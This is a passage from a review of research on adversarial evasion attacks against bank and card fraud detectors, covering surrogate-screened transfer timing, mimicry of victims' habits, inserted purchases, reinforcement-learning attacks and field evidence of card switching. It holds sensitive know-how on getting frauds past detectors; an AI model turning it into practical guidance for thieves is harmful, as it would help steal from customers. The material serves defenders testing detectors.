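Banks also compute inputs from other inputs. Melo and colleagues give the example of how many standard deviations a payment lies above the card's recent average. The three earlier transfers here have a mean of €50 and a sample standard deviation of €10, so the €200 transfer is 15 standard deviations above the mean.

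In malware research, Pierazzi and colleagues found it generally infeasible to predict how such side effects will change an attack's success. Prediction is easier for payments, because anyone who has the customer's history and the bank's formulas can compute the inputs that a proposed transfer would produce. Working backwards from a desired row of inputs is harder. Lunghi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a matching transaction is generally extremely hard to find and may not exist.

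Some later attacks leave out this step. In one example from *Foe for Fraud* (2025), a fraudulent card payment gets past a logistic regression model after its anonymous columns shift by about 2.2 each, while its time and amount barely change. As with the CCFD data, an outsider can't trace such columns back to a payment. The result shows that the model is sensitive to its inputs, but not that a payer could exploit it.

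Newer detectors still rely on aggregates. In *SR-Fraud* (2026), a language model decides whether to block a payment based partly on the number of payments in the last 10 and 30 minutes and the shortest and median gaps between payments.

### How a later time changes the inputs

If the fraudster waits, the older transfers drop out of the windows one by one. The table assumes that the customer makes no other transfers in the meantime.

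| Time of the €200 transfer | Count, last hour | Sum, last hour | Count, last 24 hours | Sum, last 24 hours | Mean, last 24 hours | Hours since previous transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 21:00 | 2 | €250 | 4 | €350 | €87.50 | 0.5 |
| Monday 22:00 | 1 | €200 | 4 | €350 | €87.50 | 1.5 |
| Tuesday 10:00 | 1 | €200 | 3 | €310 | €103.33 | 13.5 |
| Tuesday 14:00 | 1 | €200 | 2 | €250 | €125.00 | 17.5 |
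| Tuesday 21:00 | 1 | €200 | 1 | €200 | €200.00 | 24.5 |

Waiting from Monday to Tuesday lowers the daily count and sum but raises the daily mean, so the fraud score could rise or fall. The attacker can't combine Tuesday's low count with Monday's low mean.

In this example, the daily sum after a €200 transfer can only be €350, €310, €250 or €200. To bring the sum down to €170, the fraudster has to steal less, such as €20 on Monday night or €120 at 14:00 on Tuesday.

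Each fraud also becomes part of the history for the next one. If the fraudster sends €200 at 21:00 on Monday and another €200 at 22:00, the second transfer has a daily count of 5 and a daily sum of €550. A test that adds several frauds to one account must therefore recompute the aggregates after each one.

Some of these updates are simple. In an example from Melo and colleagues, a card's hourly sum is 1,200 and the attacker cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, so the new sum is 1,150. Changing the time takes more work because the software has to look up which payments fall in the new window. Melo and colleagues had to do this many times during adversarial training, so they estimated the results. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large merchant, they used the average value for the new hour. For cards with few payments, they trained a regression model on time shifts of between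 a minute and a week. These estimates could produce a row that no real payment time would produce, so a tester who uses them should recompute the successful attacks exactly.

### Screening transfers with a surrogate

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) is the main study of attacks through raw transactions. Its attacker starts with a proposed transfer instead of working backwards from a desired row. The attacker computes the transfer's aggregates from the victim's history, runs the result through a surrogate model, and sends the transfer to the bank unless the surrogate classifies it as fraudulent.

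Carminati and colleagues used two datasets of online transfers from one banking group. One has 548,833 transactions by 53,243 customers from January 2012 to August 2013, and the other has 470,801 transactions by 58,481 customers from October 2014 to February 2015. The researchers had removed all frauds from both, so they worked with bank staff to invent new ones, which made up about 1 per cent of the transactions. Some imitated a thief using stolen login details on another device, and others imitated malware acting from the victim's device.

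The detectors' inputs included counts, sums and means over an hour, a day, a week and a month. Some of these aggregates covered all of a customer's transfers, and others only those to the same recipient or from the same internet address. In one of the three feature sets, the amount was the only one of 27 inputs that didn't depend on past transactions.

The attacker controlled only the amount and the time. The money always went to an account the victim had never paid, and the connection came from a domestic internet address. Three strategies set the amounts in advance.

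| Strategy | Victims | Planned frauds per victim | Amount of each | Planned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | €2,500 | €4 million |
| 2 | 160 | 10 | €10,000 | €16 million |
| 3 | 320 | 5 | €15,000 | €24 million |

Each strategy fixed the amount, so the search within it covered only the time. Trying every possible second would take too long, so the search concentrated on the moments when an earlier transfer enters or leaves a window. A window's count and sum change only at those moments, as in the table of waiting times.

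Carminati and colleagues tested four levels of knowledge:

- The black-box attacker trains the surrogate on the older dataset, with features of the attacker's own choice.
- The black-box attacker with data has the newer dataset, on which the bank trained its detector, but still doesn't know its features or algorithm.
- The grey-box attacker knows how the bank computes its features but has only the older dataset.
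- The white-box attacker uses a copy of the detector as the surrogate.

At every level, the attacker also has at least a month of the victim's transactions, about 18 on average. The first three attackers always use a random forest as the surrogate.

### Results against six detectors

Five of the detectors were a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost, logistic regression and an active-learning system, which combines anomaly detection with a random forest that learns from analysts' feedback. The sixth was Banksealer, which the bank already used. Each detector trained on data from October to January and flagged the riskiest 1 per cent of February's transactions, about as many as the bank could check by hand. The researchers ran every experiment ten times with different victims.

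The table shows the black-box results beside each detector's recall on ordinary synthetic frauds. In the strategy columns, the first figure is the evasion rate and the second is the share of victims for whom the bank caught at least one fraud.

| Detector | Recall before attack | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63% / 93% | 60% / 84% | 62% / 68% |
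| Neural network | 86.7% | 85% / 44% | 89% / 27% | 88% / 22% |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80% / 69% | 84% / 49% | 87% / 26% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100% / 0% | 99% / 1% | 98% / 5% |
| Active learning | 89.7% | 54% / 100% | 71% / 83% | 84% / 36% |
| Banksealer | 11.5% | 95% / 6% | 81% / 20% | 75% / 26% |

The evasion rate covers only the frauds the attacker sent. For most detectors, the surrogate filtered out 41.5 per cent of the planned frauds in strategy 1, 50.4 per cent in strategy 2 and 30.3 per cent in strategy 3. An attacker with a stricter surrogate would send fewer frauds and should have a higher evasion rate, so the rate is hard to interpret without the share filtered out.

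An attack with a high evasion rate can still be discovered. In strategy 1, each victim was targeted with about 12 frauds on average. The random forest missed 63 per cent of these frauds but caught at least one for 93 per cent of victims. If the bank blocks an account after the first confirmed fraud, the number of frauds that succeed depends heavily on how early that one occurs. Carminati and colleagues concluded that the risk of discovery made the attack unattractive against a random forest.

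Recall before the attack matters when comparing detectors. Logistic regression missed more than half of the ordinary frauds. Banksealer missed 88.5 per cent of them, a larger share than it missed in strategies 2 and 3, although the comparison is rough because the attacks used different amounts and patterns from the earlier frauds. The random forest provides better evidence that the attack works. The share of frauds it missed rose from 3.8 per cent to at least 60 per cent, although the different amounts may explain some of the rise. The study has no control that sends the same frauds at random times without screening, which would be the clearest test of the surrogate.

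### Comparing the money stolen

Carminati and colleagues write that they chose the three strategies to keep both the number of frauds and the total amount the same. Each strategy consists of 1,600 planned frauds, but the planned totals are €4 million, €16 million and €24 million. If no frauds were blocked, an attacker using the third strategy would therefore steal six times as much as one using the first.

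Against the random forest, the black-box attacker stole €0.65 million, €2.72 million and €8.08 million with the three strategies, or 16, 17 and 34 per cent of the planned totals. The third strategy also took the largest share of its planned total against every other detector except Banksealer. The reason is unclear because the strategies differ in the amount, the number of frauds per victim and the number of victims. Sending five frauds instead of twenty raises a victim's counts less, and this may matter more than the larger amounts.

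The losses are also smaller than the evasion rates suggest. In strategy 1, the attacker sent about 936 frauds. If the random forest had passed 63 per cent of them, the loss would have been €1.47 million, but the reported loss was €650,507, which corresponds to about 260 frauds, or 28 per cent of those sent. The evasion rate is an average over victims, so a victim who received two frauds counts as much as one who received twenty. This may explain part of the gap, but the paper doesn't discuss it. For logistic regression, which passed nearly all the frauds, the reported loss matches the evasion rate.

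The limit on how many transactions the bank can flag also affects the results. The newer dataset averages about 94,000 transactions a month, so if February was typical, the bank could flag only about 940. The attacker sent about 1,115 frauds under the third strategy, so even a perfect detector would have missed some. A smaller attack might have had a lower evasion rate against the same model.

The data limits how far these numbers apply elsewhere. The same team designed the frauds used to train the detectors and those used to attack them, and real thieves may behave differently. Both datasets come from one bank, so even the attacker with old data has learned from that bank's customers. Carminati and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that they didn't assess the cost of false alarms. A detector that resists evasion by flagging many genuine transfers might be too expensive to use.

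### Why extra knowledge helped so little

The table shows the range of evasion rates across the three strategies.

| Attacker | Surrogate's training data | Surrogate's features | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 2012–13 | Attacker's choice | 60–63% | 85–89% |
| Black-box with data | 2014–15 | Attacker's choice | 57–59% | 87–89% |
| Grey-box | 2012–13 | Same as the bank's | 52–65% | 85–93% |
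| White-box | 2014–15 | Same as the bank's | 100% | 100% |

Access to the bank's own training data slightly reduced evasion of the random forest. Knowledge of the features helped in two of the three strategies and hurt in the third. The active-learning system was an exception. The grey-box attacker evaded it 64 to 90 per cent of the time, and the black-box attacker 54 to 84 per cent. But the grey-box attacker's surrogate also withheld more frauds, which could explain the difference.

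Getting only the correct data or only the correct features would probably have helped the black-box attacker little. The old dataset describes customers of the same bank, and both feature sets summarise their habits with similar counts and sums. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that success against a target depends partly on how closely the surrogate's behaviour aligns with the target's. Correct features with old data, or correct data with other features, may not make the surrogate behave much more like the target. Carminati and colleagues likewise conclude that each piece of knowledge has little value on its own.

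With the amount and recipient fixed, the attacker can use a better surrogate only to choose a better time or to withhold more of the frauds that the bank would catch. The white-box attacker's surrogate is a copy of the detector, and the researchers tuned it cautiously, so the 100 per cent evasion rate follows from the design. Against the random forest, the attacker achieved that rate by withholding 61 to 69 per cent of the planned frauds.

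An attacker with full knowledge is therefore sure to avoid detection but doesn't always steal more. In strategy 1, the white-box attacker stole €1.58 million from the bank with the random forest, more than twice the black-box attacker's €0.65 million. In strategy 3, the white-box attacker stole less than the black-box attacker, €7.70 million versus €8.08 million against the random forest and €5.28 million versus €11.67 million against Banksealer. Carminati and colleagues treat the white-box losses as an upper bound, but the bound applies only to an attacker who won't risk any detection, since one willing to lose some accounts could take more.

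### Changing the aggregates directly

An appendix to the 2020 study tests an attacker who can edit the aggregates, which would require an insider able to write rows directly into the bank's system. Carminati and colleagues trained a neural network on the older dataset and used three attacks from image research to change fraudulent transactions until the network classified them as legitimate. They then tested the changed rows on a random forest trained on the same data and features.

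| Attack | Fooled the neural network | Fooled the random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient method | 99.3% | 16.1% |
| JSMA, which changes the most influential features first | 98.2% | 16.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which seeks a small overall change | 12.0% | 9.3% |

Two of the attacks nearly always worked on the network, but none transferred to other models in more than about 16 per cent of cases. The attacks also made large changes, more than doubling some inputs. Even an insider would have gained little from them without access to the target model.

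The main attack's evasion rate of 60 to 63 per cent isn't directly comparable with the appendix's low transfer rate, because it excludes the frauds that the surrogate filtered out and because that surrogate was a random forest. The low transfer rate contrasts with the loan experiments in the last section, where records made against one neural network fooled a random forest more often than a direct attack did. One possible reason is that JSMA stops as soon as the network's prediction changes, which may leave a record close to the boundary between fraud and genuine. The later loan attacks used stronger searches that could push records further. The appendix is therefore weak evidence that tree models resist transferred attacks in general.

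### An earlier attack on Banksealer

Two years earlier, the same group attacked Banksealer using detailed knowledge of how it works. In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) used 718,927 transfers by 92,653 customers of a large Italian bank. They call their method a mimicry attack because it disguises frauds as the victim's normal behaviour.

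Banksealer learns how often each customer's transfers have certain amounts, times, recipients and locations. Its risk score for a transfer *z* is

$$\mathrm{risk}(z) = \mathrm{amount}(z) \times \sum_i w_i \log\frac{1}{f_i(z)} ,$$

where $f_i(z)$ is the scaled frequency of the transfer's value for feature *i* and $w_i$ is that feature's weight. Rare values and large amounts both raise the score. A second check sets limits on the customer's total spending and on the number of transfers per day and per month. Each limit is the customer's average plus one standard deviation.

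The attacker chooses amounts and times to steal as much money as possible while keeping every transfer below a target risk score and staying within the three limits. Suppose a customer spends €900 a month on average, with a standard deviation of €300. The limit is €1,200, so if the customer spends the usual €900, the attacker can steal €300. But the paper's formula counts only the fraudulent transfers towards the limit, which would allow €1,200 of fraud on top of the customer's own spending. The paper's description of the attack suggests that €300 is the intended figure.

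In the cautious version of the attack, the researchers sent only 1 per cent of their generated frauds, about 100. Analysts who checked the riskiest 1 per cent of transfers would have found 19 or 20 per cent of these frauds, depending on the target risk score, when the data covered only customers with a long enough history. They would have found only 5 to 8 per cent when it also covered newer and less active customers. To find every fraud, they would have had to check the riskiest 5 per cent of transfers for customers with a long enough history and the riskiest 11 per cent for all customers.

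In the full version, the attacker sent about 10,000 frauds. The top 1 per cent of the ranking held only 3 or 4 per cent of them, mainly because there were far more frauds than places in that group. For well-known customers, 82 to 90 per cent of the transfers in the group were fraudulent. If analysts could check as many transfers as there were frauds, they would catch as many as 88 per cent of the frauds. The paper's introduction gives a detection rate of up to 80 per cent and its conclusion gives 70, but none of these three rates applies to a bank that can check only 1 per cent of its transfers.

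The limits on spending and frequency gave almost no protection because the attacker had planned around them. The frequency-based score did better, since an unfamiliar recipient still counted against the transfer.

The 2018 attacker needs to know Banksealer's method and estimate its settings well. The 2020 attacker uses a surrogate instead, but cannot optimise each amount. Results can also depend heavily on the detector's settings and the test data. In 2018, Banksealer ranked 81 per cent of an ordinary mix of frauds in the top 1 per cent for well-known customers. In 2020, its recall was 11.5 per cent before any attack. Carminati and colleagues attribute this to keeping the bank analysts' settings, which mainly treat transactions from abroad as suspicious.

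### Access to the victim's history

Both attacks require the victim's past transactions, which the attacker would have to get through malware or stolen login details. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) object that getting this data is much harder than stealing or copying a card and would limit how many people a thief could attack. They also cite evidence that most fraudsters don't adapt their first fraud on a stolen card to the cardholder's habits. The objection about access is stronger for card payments than for online banking, which the 2018 and 2020 studies cover, because someone who can log in to a bank account can often read its recent transactions.

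Some accounts are also easier to exploit than others. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) used data from an online shopping platform and a surrogate model that reads sequences of transactions to predict which customers' accounts would allow the most fraud. Attacking the 100 most vulnerable accounts instead of random ones increased the money stolen by 30 per cent when the attacker used adversarial changes, and by 166 per cent when the attacker chose amounts and times at random. An average evasion rate can therefore hide a group of customers the detector protects poorly. A bank can run the same calculation and set a lower alert threshold for those accounts.

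An attacker with a customer's complete history still can't work out every input, because many card detectors also use aggregates for the terminal, such as its recent fraud rate, which depend on other people's payments. Lunghi and colleagues therefore divide a transaction's features into those the attacker controls, such as the amount, those the attacker knows but can't change, such as the card number, and those the attacker doesn't know. The surrogate method needs a value for every input it uses, so the attacker would have to guess the terminal aggregates or leave them out.

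## Transaction histories, merchant codes and repeated attempts

Some models take individual transactions as input instead of sums and averages. Each transaction typically has a merchant category code, an amount and a time. The model first replaces the code with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Codes with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. A recurrent network, such as a GRU or an LSTM, then processes the transactions in order and updates a running summary after each one, while a transformer compares all the transactions with one another. Both produce a summary of the whole history, which the model turns into a score.

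Suppose a customer spends €42 at a supermarket on Monday, €12 at a pharmacy on Tuesday and €55 at a petrol station on Thursday. An attack could replace the pharmacy with a bookshop or add a €9 bookshop purchase on Friday. Each edit affects one entry, but the customer can make only the second. As in the earlier examples, a different code means a different merchant, and the bank has already recorded Tuesday's payment. The customer can add Friday's purchase by spending €9 at a bookshop.

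### Replacing and adding purchases

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) tests both kinds of edit on four datasets from three financial institutions. Two of the datasets are used to predict a client's age group, one to predict whether the client will leave, and one to predict default on a consumer loan. None of these tasks is fraud detection, and clients have an obvious reason to cheat only in the loan task. The average history length ranges from 43 to 268 entries across the datasets. The target model was trained on 65 per cent of each dataset and the attacker's surrogate on the other 35 per cent. Both were GRUs in the main tests.

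The gradient attack picks an entry, moves its embedding in the FGSM direction, and substitutes the code whose embedding is closest to the result. To add purchases, it appends random entries and then alters only those. The sampling attack uses a language model trained on transaction histories to propose codes that fit the context. It generates many versions of the history and keeps the one that fools the surrogate most.

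A third version puts a plausibility condition on the gradient attack. It accepts a new code only if a language model gives the result a perplexity below a set threshold. For a sequence of *n* entries, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PP}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = P(x_1,\dots,x_n)^{-1/n} ,$$

so a low value means that the sequence looks ordinary. If the language model gives two entries probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If the second probability is only 0.02, the perplexity is 10.

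The table shows the share of predictions that changed, with the average number of replaced or added entries in brackets.

| Attack | Age, first dataset | Age, second dataset | Client leaving | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, replacing | 51% (1.8) | 79% (3.5) | 53% (8.7) | 33% (8.4) |
| The same with the plausibility condition | 50% (1.8) | 80% (3.5) | 56% (8.8) | 33% (7.8) |
| Gradient, adding | 53% (4) | 81% (4) | 54% (4) | 56% (6) |
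| Sampling, replacing | 55% (12.9) | 71% (5.2) | 31% (14.8) | 22% (5.7) |
| Sampling, adding | 51% (2) | 75% (2) | 38% (2) | 27% (6) |

Fursov and colleagues write that changing no more than two entries on average fools a model at least 80 per cent of the time. Their results support this only on the second age dataset, where an attack variant that adds purchases one at a time changed 88 per cent of predictions with two purchases. On the loan data, the best attack needed six purchases to change 56 per cent of predictions.

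Even that figure probably overstates the threat to a lender, because it counts a changed prediction in either direction as a success. Some of the changes may turn a good borrower into a predicted defaulter, which no applicant wants. The published figures don't separate the two directions.

The plausibility condition made almost no difference to the success rate. But the attack rewrites past entries, and the condition requires only that the merchant codes form a likely sequence. A client who has already shopped elsewhere cannot produce that sequence, even if it is likely.

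Cheap purchases appeared to work nearly as well as expensive ones. In a separate test on the first age dataset, adding one purchase changed 91 per cent of predictions when the amount was capped at 300 and 96 per cent when the cap was 100,000. Fursov and colleagues conclude that the model relies mostly on the merchant code. The attacker in this test may have had full access to the target model, because four added purchases changed just 53 per cent of predictions in the main test. With full access, four purchases changed every prediction on that dataset.

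An attacker who guesses the wrong type of model may do much worse. When the target was an LSTM and the surrogate was a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns anywhere in the history, adding purchases changed only 20 per cent of predictions on the second age dataset, but 70 per cent on the first. In the client-leaving data, long histories were harder to attack than short ones, perhaps because a few new purchases count for less among hundreds of old ones.

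Fursov and colleagues tried two defences. Adversarial training on about 15,000 altered histories made a model robust to most of the attacks, one attack at a time, but the sampling attack still partly worked. The second defence was a separate classifier for detecting altered histories. On an equal mix of real and altered histories, it was right 97 to 100 per cent of the time when the attack had added purchases, but only 42 to 66 per cent of the time, close to guessing, when the sampling attack had replaced entries.

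This helps defenders, because the payer can carry out only the attack that is easy to recognise. The gradient attack kept adding the same few codes, and on the first age dataset only 11 per cent of its additions matched a code already in the client's history. In practice, though, altered histories would be rare. If one history in 1,000 contains an attack, a classifier that is right 99 per cent of the time raises about ten false alarms for each attack it catches. The tested classifier also trained on the attacks it later had to recognise, and a new attack might look different.

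### Inserting a fraud into a customer's history

Doytshman and colleagues applied the idea to fraud, using 3.2 million purchases that 556,256 customers of a shopping platform made between 2010 and 2012. They assume the attacker has taken over an account and can choose the amount, time and type of item for a purchase.

The attacker's surrogate is an LSTM autoencoder, a network that compresses ten consecutive purchases and then tries to reconstruct them. A large reconstruction error suggests that something in the sequence is unusual. A fraudulent purchase first appears at the end of a ten-purchase window, then moves toward the start of later windows as the customer continues to shop. It goes undetected only if every window containing it looks normal.

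The attack calculates a change to the purchase for every window and averages the changes. It repeats this with different step sizes, then picks the version that yields the most stolen money or the one that goes undetected longest. The baselines were choosing a purchase at random and predicting what the customer would spend next. The target in the main test was a one-class support vector machine, which is trained only on normal purchases.

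The table compares random customers with the 100 that the attacker's model ranked as most exposed. The figures for the exposed customers are the best from any of four ranking models when the attacker had data on 1,921 accounts.

| How the attacker chose the purchase | Undetected: random customers | Undetected: exposed customers | Stolen per customer: random | Stolen per customer: exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
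| At random | 24% | 38% | €215 | €574 |
| Predicted amount | 36% | 58% | €245 | €542 |
| Optimised for late detection | 93% | 99% | €2,532 | €3,196 |
| Optimised for profit | 87% | 92% | €2,747 | €3,602 |

Doytshman and colleagues report that the optimised attack went undetected 92 to 98 per cent of the time, but several features of the test favour the attacker. The detector had no fraud labels and only a few fields. The attack also inserts purchases into a finished history, so it can adjust them to fit what the customer bought afterwards, which a real thief couldn't know. It scales values up or down, which makes sense for an amount but not for a category number, and the published algorithm has no step that restores a valid category. The formula for the undetected rate uses the surrogate's classifications, although according to the description of the tests, the platform's detector classified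 the purchases.

The differences between customers are more useful to a defender than the overall undetected rate. Targeting exposed customers raised the undetected rate by more than half when the thief chose purchases at random, but almost every customer was already exposed when the thief optimised the purchases. Extra protection for the customers whom the detector serves worst should therefore help most against unsophisticated thieves. A bank worried about optimised attacks needs a better detector for all its customers.

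Exposure was associated with the average purchase amount, the average gap between purchases and how much the amounts varied. A lower alert threshold for customers with irregular spending would catch more fraud but also stop more of their genuine purchases, because those look unusual too. Doytshman and colleagues also suggest asking for a second proof of identity, which would inconvenience these customers less than refusing the payment.

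The study kept only customers with at least 30 purchases, 6,405 in all or about 1 per cent of the total, so its ranking leaves out most of the people who may need it. Because Fursov and colleagues found short histories easier to attack, a bank should measure its detection rate for new and occasional customers separately.

### Learning from attempts that can't be undone

The attackers described so far could try out as many versions as they liked on a surrogate model. Lunghi and colleagues argued in 2023 that a card thief without one has to learn from real payments. Every attempt is irrevocable and puts one of a limited number of cards at risk. The bank also keeps updating its detector as customers' habits change, so what the thief has learned may no longer hold. They asked how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat, but didn't answer the question.

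Such a thief must choose between trying new kinds of payment, which may reveal a better one, and repeating a kind that has already worked, which brings in money now. Researchers call this the exploration–exploitation trade-off. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, addresses this trade-off. Lunghi and colleagues used it to build FRAUD-RLA, an attack that needs neither a surrogate nor the victim's history.

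They write a transaction as

$$x = \langle x_c,\, x_k,\, x_u \rangle ,$$

where $x_c$, $x_k$ and $x_u$ are the controlled, known and unknown fields from the last section. The state is the complete transaction, but the attacker observes only $x_k$. The action is a choice of $x_c$. The reward is 1 if the detector passes the payment and 0 if it blocks it, and the next attempt starts with new values of $x_k$ and $x_u$.

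The attacker draws each action from a normal distribution whose mean μ and covariance Σ depend on the known fields:

$$x_c \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x_k),\, \Sigma(x_k)\big), \qquad \text{reward} = 1 - f(x_c, x_k, x_u) .$$

Here *f* is 1 when the detector blocks the payment. A small neural network produces μ and Σ, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the network in limited steps to make rewarded choices more likely. The covariance Σ lets fields vary together because some values, such as a luxury shop and a large amount, often occur in the same payment.

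Suppose the thief controls only the amount. He tries €300 on one card and the bank blocks it, then €80 on two others, and both payments pass. The method shifts its distribution of amounts towards €80. The next €80 payment may still fail because that card has already been used many times that day, which the thief can't see. The method therefore learns which amounts pass most often across many cards whose histories are hidden from the thief.

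Lunghi and colleagues compared FRAUD-RLA with mimicry, which fits a statistical distribution to genuine transactions and draws values from it for the fields the attacker controls. Mimicry had an advantage because it started with at least 1,000 genuine transactions, while FRAUD-RLA started with none. Each target combined a random forest or a neural network with a rule that rejects extreme values. The table gives the percentage of payments that passed, and the last three columns are averages from the first attempt onwards.

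| Data and attacker's control | Detector | Best mimicry | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, every field controlled | Random forest | 86 | 15 | 37 | 75 |
| | Neural network | 90 | 72 | 86 | 89 |
| Simulated, customer and terminal aggregates unknown | Random forest | 26 | 24 | 25 | 28 |
| | Neural network | 33 | 80 | 93 | 97 |
| CCFD, 25% of fields fixed and 50% unknown | Random forest | 34 | 46 | 57 | 64 |
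| | Neural network | 26 | 88 | 94 | 96 |

The test on simulated data with unknown aggregates is the closest to the situation of a thief with a stolen card. Against the random forest, the attack learned almost nothing in 4,000 attempts, and its 28 per cent success rate was not far above the 18 per cent of ordinary frauds that the forest missed in the test data. Against the neural network, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. It must have found transaction values that the network nearly always accepts, whatever the customer's and terminal's history. A bank can test its own model for such values.

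Against the neural network, the attack oddly did better when it controlled fewer fields. The search was probably incomplete, as in the loan tests with a larger distance limit, since 4,000 attempts can explore a few fields more thoroughly than many. On other artificial datasets, the attack again easily beat mimicry against neural networks when the attacker controlled few fields, but the results against random forests were mixed. On one dataset with 64 fields, all under the attacker's control, mimicry always got past the forest, while FRAUD-RLA did so only 53 per cent of the time.

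In the formulation, a blocked payment also blocks the card. The results therefore suggest that a thief who doesn't know the aggregates would lose roughly 2,880 cards in 4,000 attempts against the random forest, but only about 120 against the neural network.

A real thief would probably need more, because the experiments leave out several of the difficulties in the threat model. The detector never changes, and no investigator blocks a card later. The reward doesn't depend on the amount, so a €1 payment counts as much as a €1,000 one and the attack may learn to steal very little. The method also can't handle categorical features, so it can't choose a merchant code. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps and present the attack as a research tool for testing detectors.

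### Transfer between detectors with unreadable columns

A thief could avoid some of these costs if payments that fool one detector also fool others. *Foe for Fraud* tested this on CCFD. FGSM with a budget of 2.2 per column reduced a logistic regression model's recall from 92 to 56 per cent. The researchers then gave the 36 altered frauds that had fooled this model to a random forest. The random forest had caught all 96 frauds in its own test before the attack, but it missed 34 of these 36, or 94 per cent.

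That transfer rate is much higher than the 16 per cent in the bank study's test of edited aggregates, perhaps because of the size of the changes. A larger budget didn't lower the first model's recall further, so many of the altered records may already be far past that model's decision boundary. The result comes from only 36 records in one dataset, so it shows that transfer from a simple model to a forest is possible but not how common it is.

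The dataset supports almost no claim about plausibility because outsiders cannot trace its 28 anonymous columns back to a purchase, though any payer could make the small changes to time and amount in the published example.

The researchers could have tested whether an altered row looks unusual beside genuine ones, which is one part of plausibility. The method that produced the columns normally orders them from most to least variable, so a shift of 2.2 is much more extreme in the 28th column than in the first. *Foe for Fraud* suggests that an anomaly detector might easily spot large changes, but reports no such test. An altered row could also pass the test and still be impossible.

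### Evasion in real payment histories

Ant International, a payments company, has published direct evidence of how people behave after a refusal. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that reads up to 300 past payments and converts each card and device identifier into a fixed pattern of bits, so a change of card or device shows up directly in the sequence. The paper, published in October, includes a case study of 2,880 payment histories that the company annotated. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reported the same figures in November, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

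The researchers plotted the model's summaries of these histories and outlined a dense group of 374, most labelled as evasion or as genuine behaviour that resembles it. The group contained 361 cases in which feedback such as a refusal led to an adjusted attempt. In 95.6 per cent of these, the next attempt was at the same merchant, and the median gap was 4.8 minutes. Of 916 such cases outside the group, 70.7 per cent stayed with the same merchant, and the median gap was 22.8 hours.

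In one transaction history, a payer whose first attempt was refused tried a new card from the same device and IP address. After a second refusal, the payer changed both the card and the device but kept the same address. This third attempt succeeded, 120 seconds after the first.

This is a simple form of adaptive evasion, since the payer changes something after each refusal and tries again. The people in this group mostly kept the same merchant and switched cards, and in the published example they also switched devices. The attacks that researchers simulate change different fields. Fursov and colleagues vary the merchant, and the FRAUD-RLA attacker can't change the card within an attempt. Tests should therefore include short bursts of attempts at one merchant with changing cards and devices.

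Nothing in the case study suggests that anyone optimised an attack. Someone can make three attempts in two minutes without a surrogate model, a gradient or any idea of how the detector works. The figures also don't measure how often fraudsters behave this way, because the researchers defined the group after seeing where evasion was concentrated, and it mixes fraud with genuine behaviour that looks like fraud. An honest customer whose card fails at a checkout will often try another one within minutes. The card's issuer may also have refused some payments for reasons such as a lack of funds, and changing cards after such a refusal isn't a response to a fraud model.

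The case study also describes account warming, in which someone slowly builds up routine-looking activity before misusing the account. This is the closest match in the field data to adding purchases to a history. The October paper says that the model's summaries of warming and evasion overlap, while the November paper calls them largely separate. Neither paper reports how long warming lasts, how many payments it takes or whether it makes a later fraud more likely to succeed. The evidence shows that people prepare accounts in advance, but not that they choose purchases to exploit a particular model.

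The payer also learns the result of each attempt within seconds, much sooner than the company receives fraud reports. Of the reports received by late October for Ant International's payments in April and May 2026, only about 66 per cent had arrived within 30 days, and it took 95 days for 95 per cent to arrive. A detector that learns new patterns of switching only from confirmed fraud will be weeks or months behind, so the company also needs immediate signals, such as the refusals themselves.

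## How noticeable a successful change is

Most of the experiments so far count an attack as successful once the model accepts the record. Zeng and colleagues argue that changing the prediction isn't enough to show success in fraud detection. A validity check, an anomaly detector or an analyst may still stop the record.

### One payment, three observers

Suppose a thief pays $400 for gift cards at 03:10, using a card whose earlier payments average $15. The payment passes a validity check because the amount is positive, the merchant matches its code and the night flag is correctly set to 1.

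An anomaly detector compares the payment with ordinary data. This one reads two columns, the amount and the card's average. On a logarithmic scale, the amount is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for all payments and the card's average is 1.5 below its own mean. Neither value is rare, but the columns have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, so they seldom differ this much. The Mahalanobis distance *D* takes that correlation into account:

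$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25}{0.36} = 22.5 .$$

*D* is therefore about 4.7. With two normally distributed columns, a cut-off of 3.03 flags 1 per cent of ordinary records, so the detector flags this payment. An analyst would probably stop it too, because gift cards are easy to resell and this cardholder makes small purchases.

If the thief instead uses a card whose average is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, *D* falls to 1.6 and the detector passes the payment. The analyst might still question gift cards bought at 03:10. The detector doesn't consider the product or the hour, because neither is in its two columns.

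Whether analysts notice a change also depends on the order of the checks. If they review only alerts, they don't initially see a payment that both the model and the anomaly detector pass, however odd it would look to them. They may find it later if another alert leads them to look through the account.

### Changing the fields that experts are expected to ignore

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, designed an attack with the human observer in mind. LowProFool assumes that an expert concentrates on the fields that matter most to the decision, such as an applicant's salary, and pays little attention to the rest. It gives each field *j* a weight $v_j$, the absolute correlation between that field and the outcome, and looks for the change δ that minimises

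$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\|\delta \odot v\|_p^2 .$$

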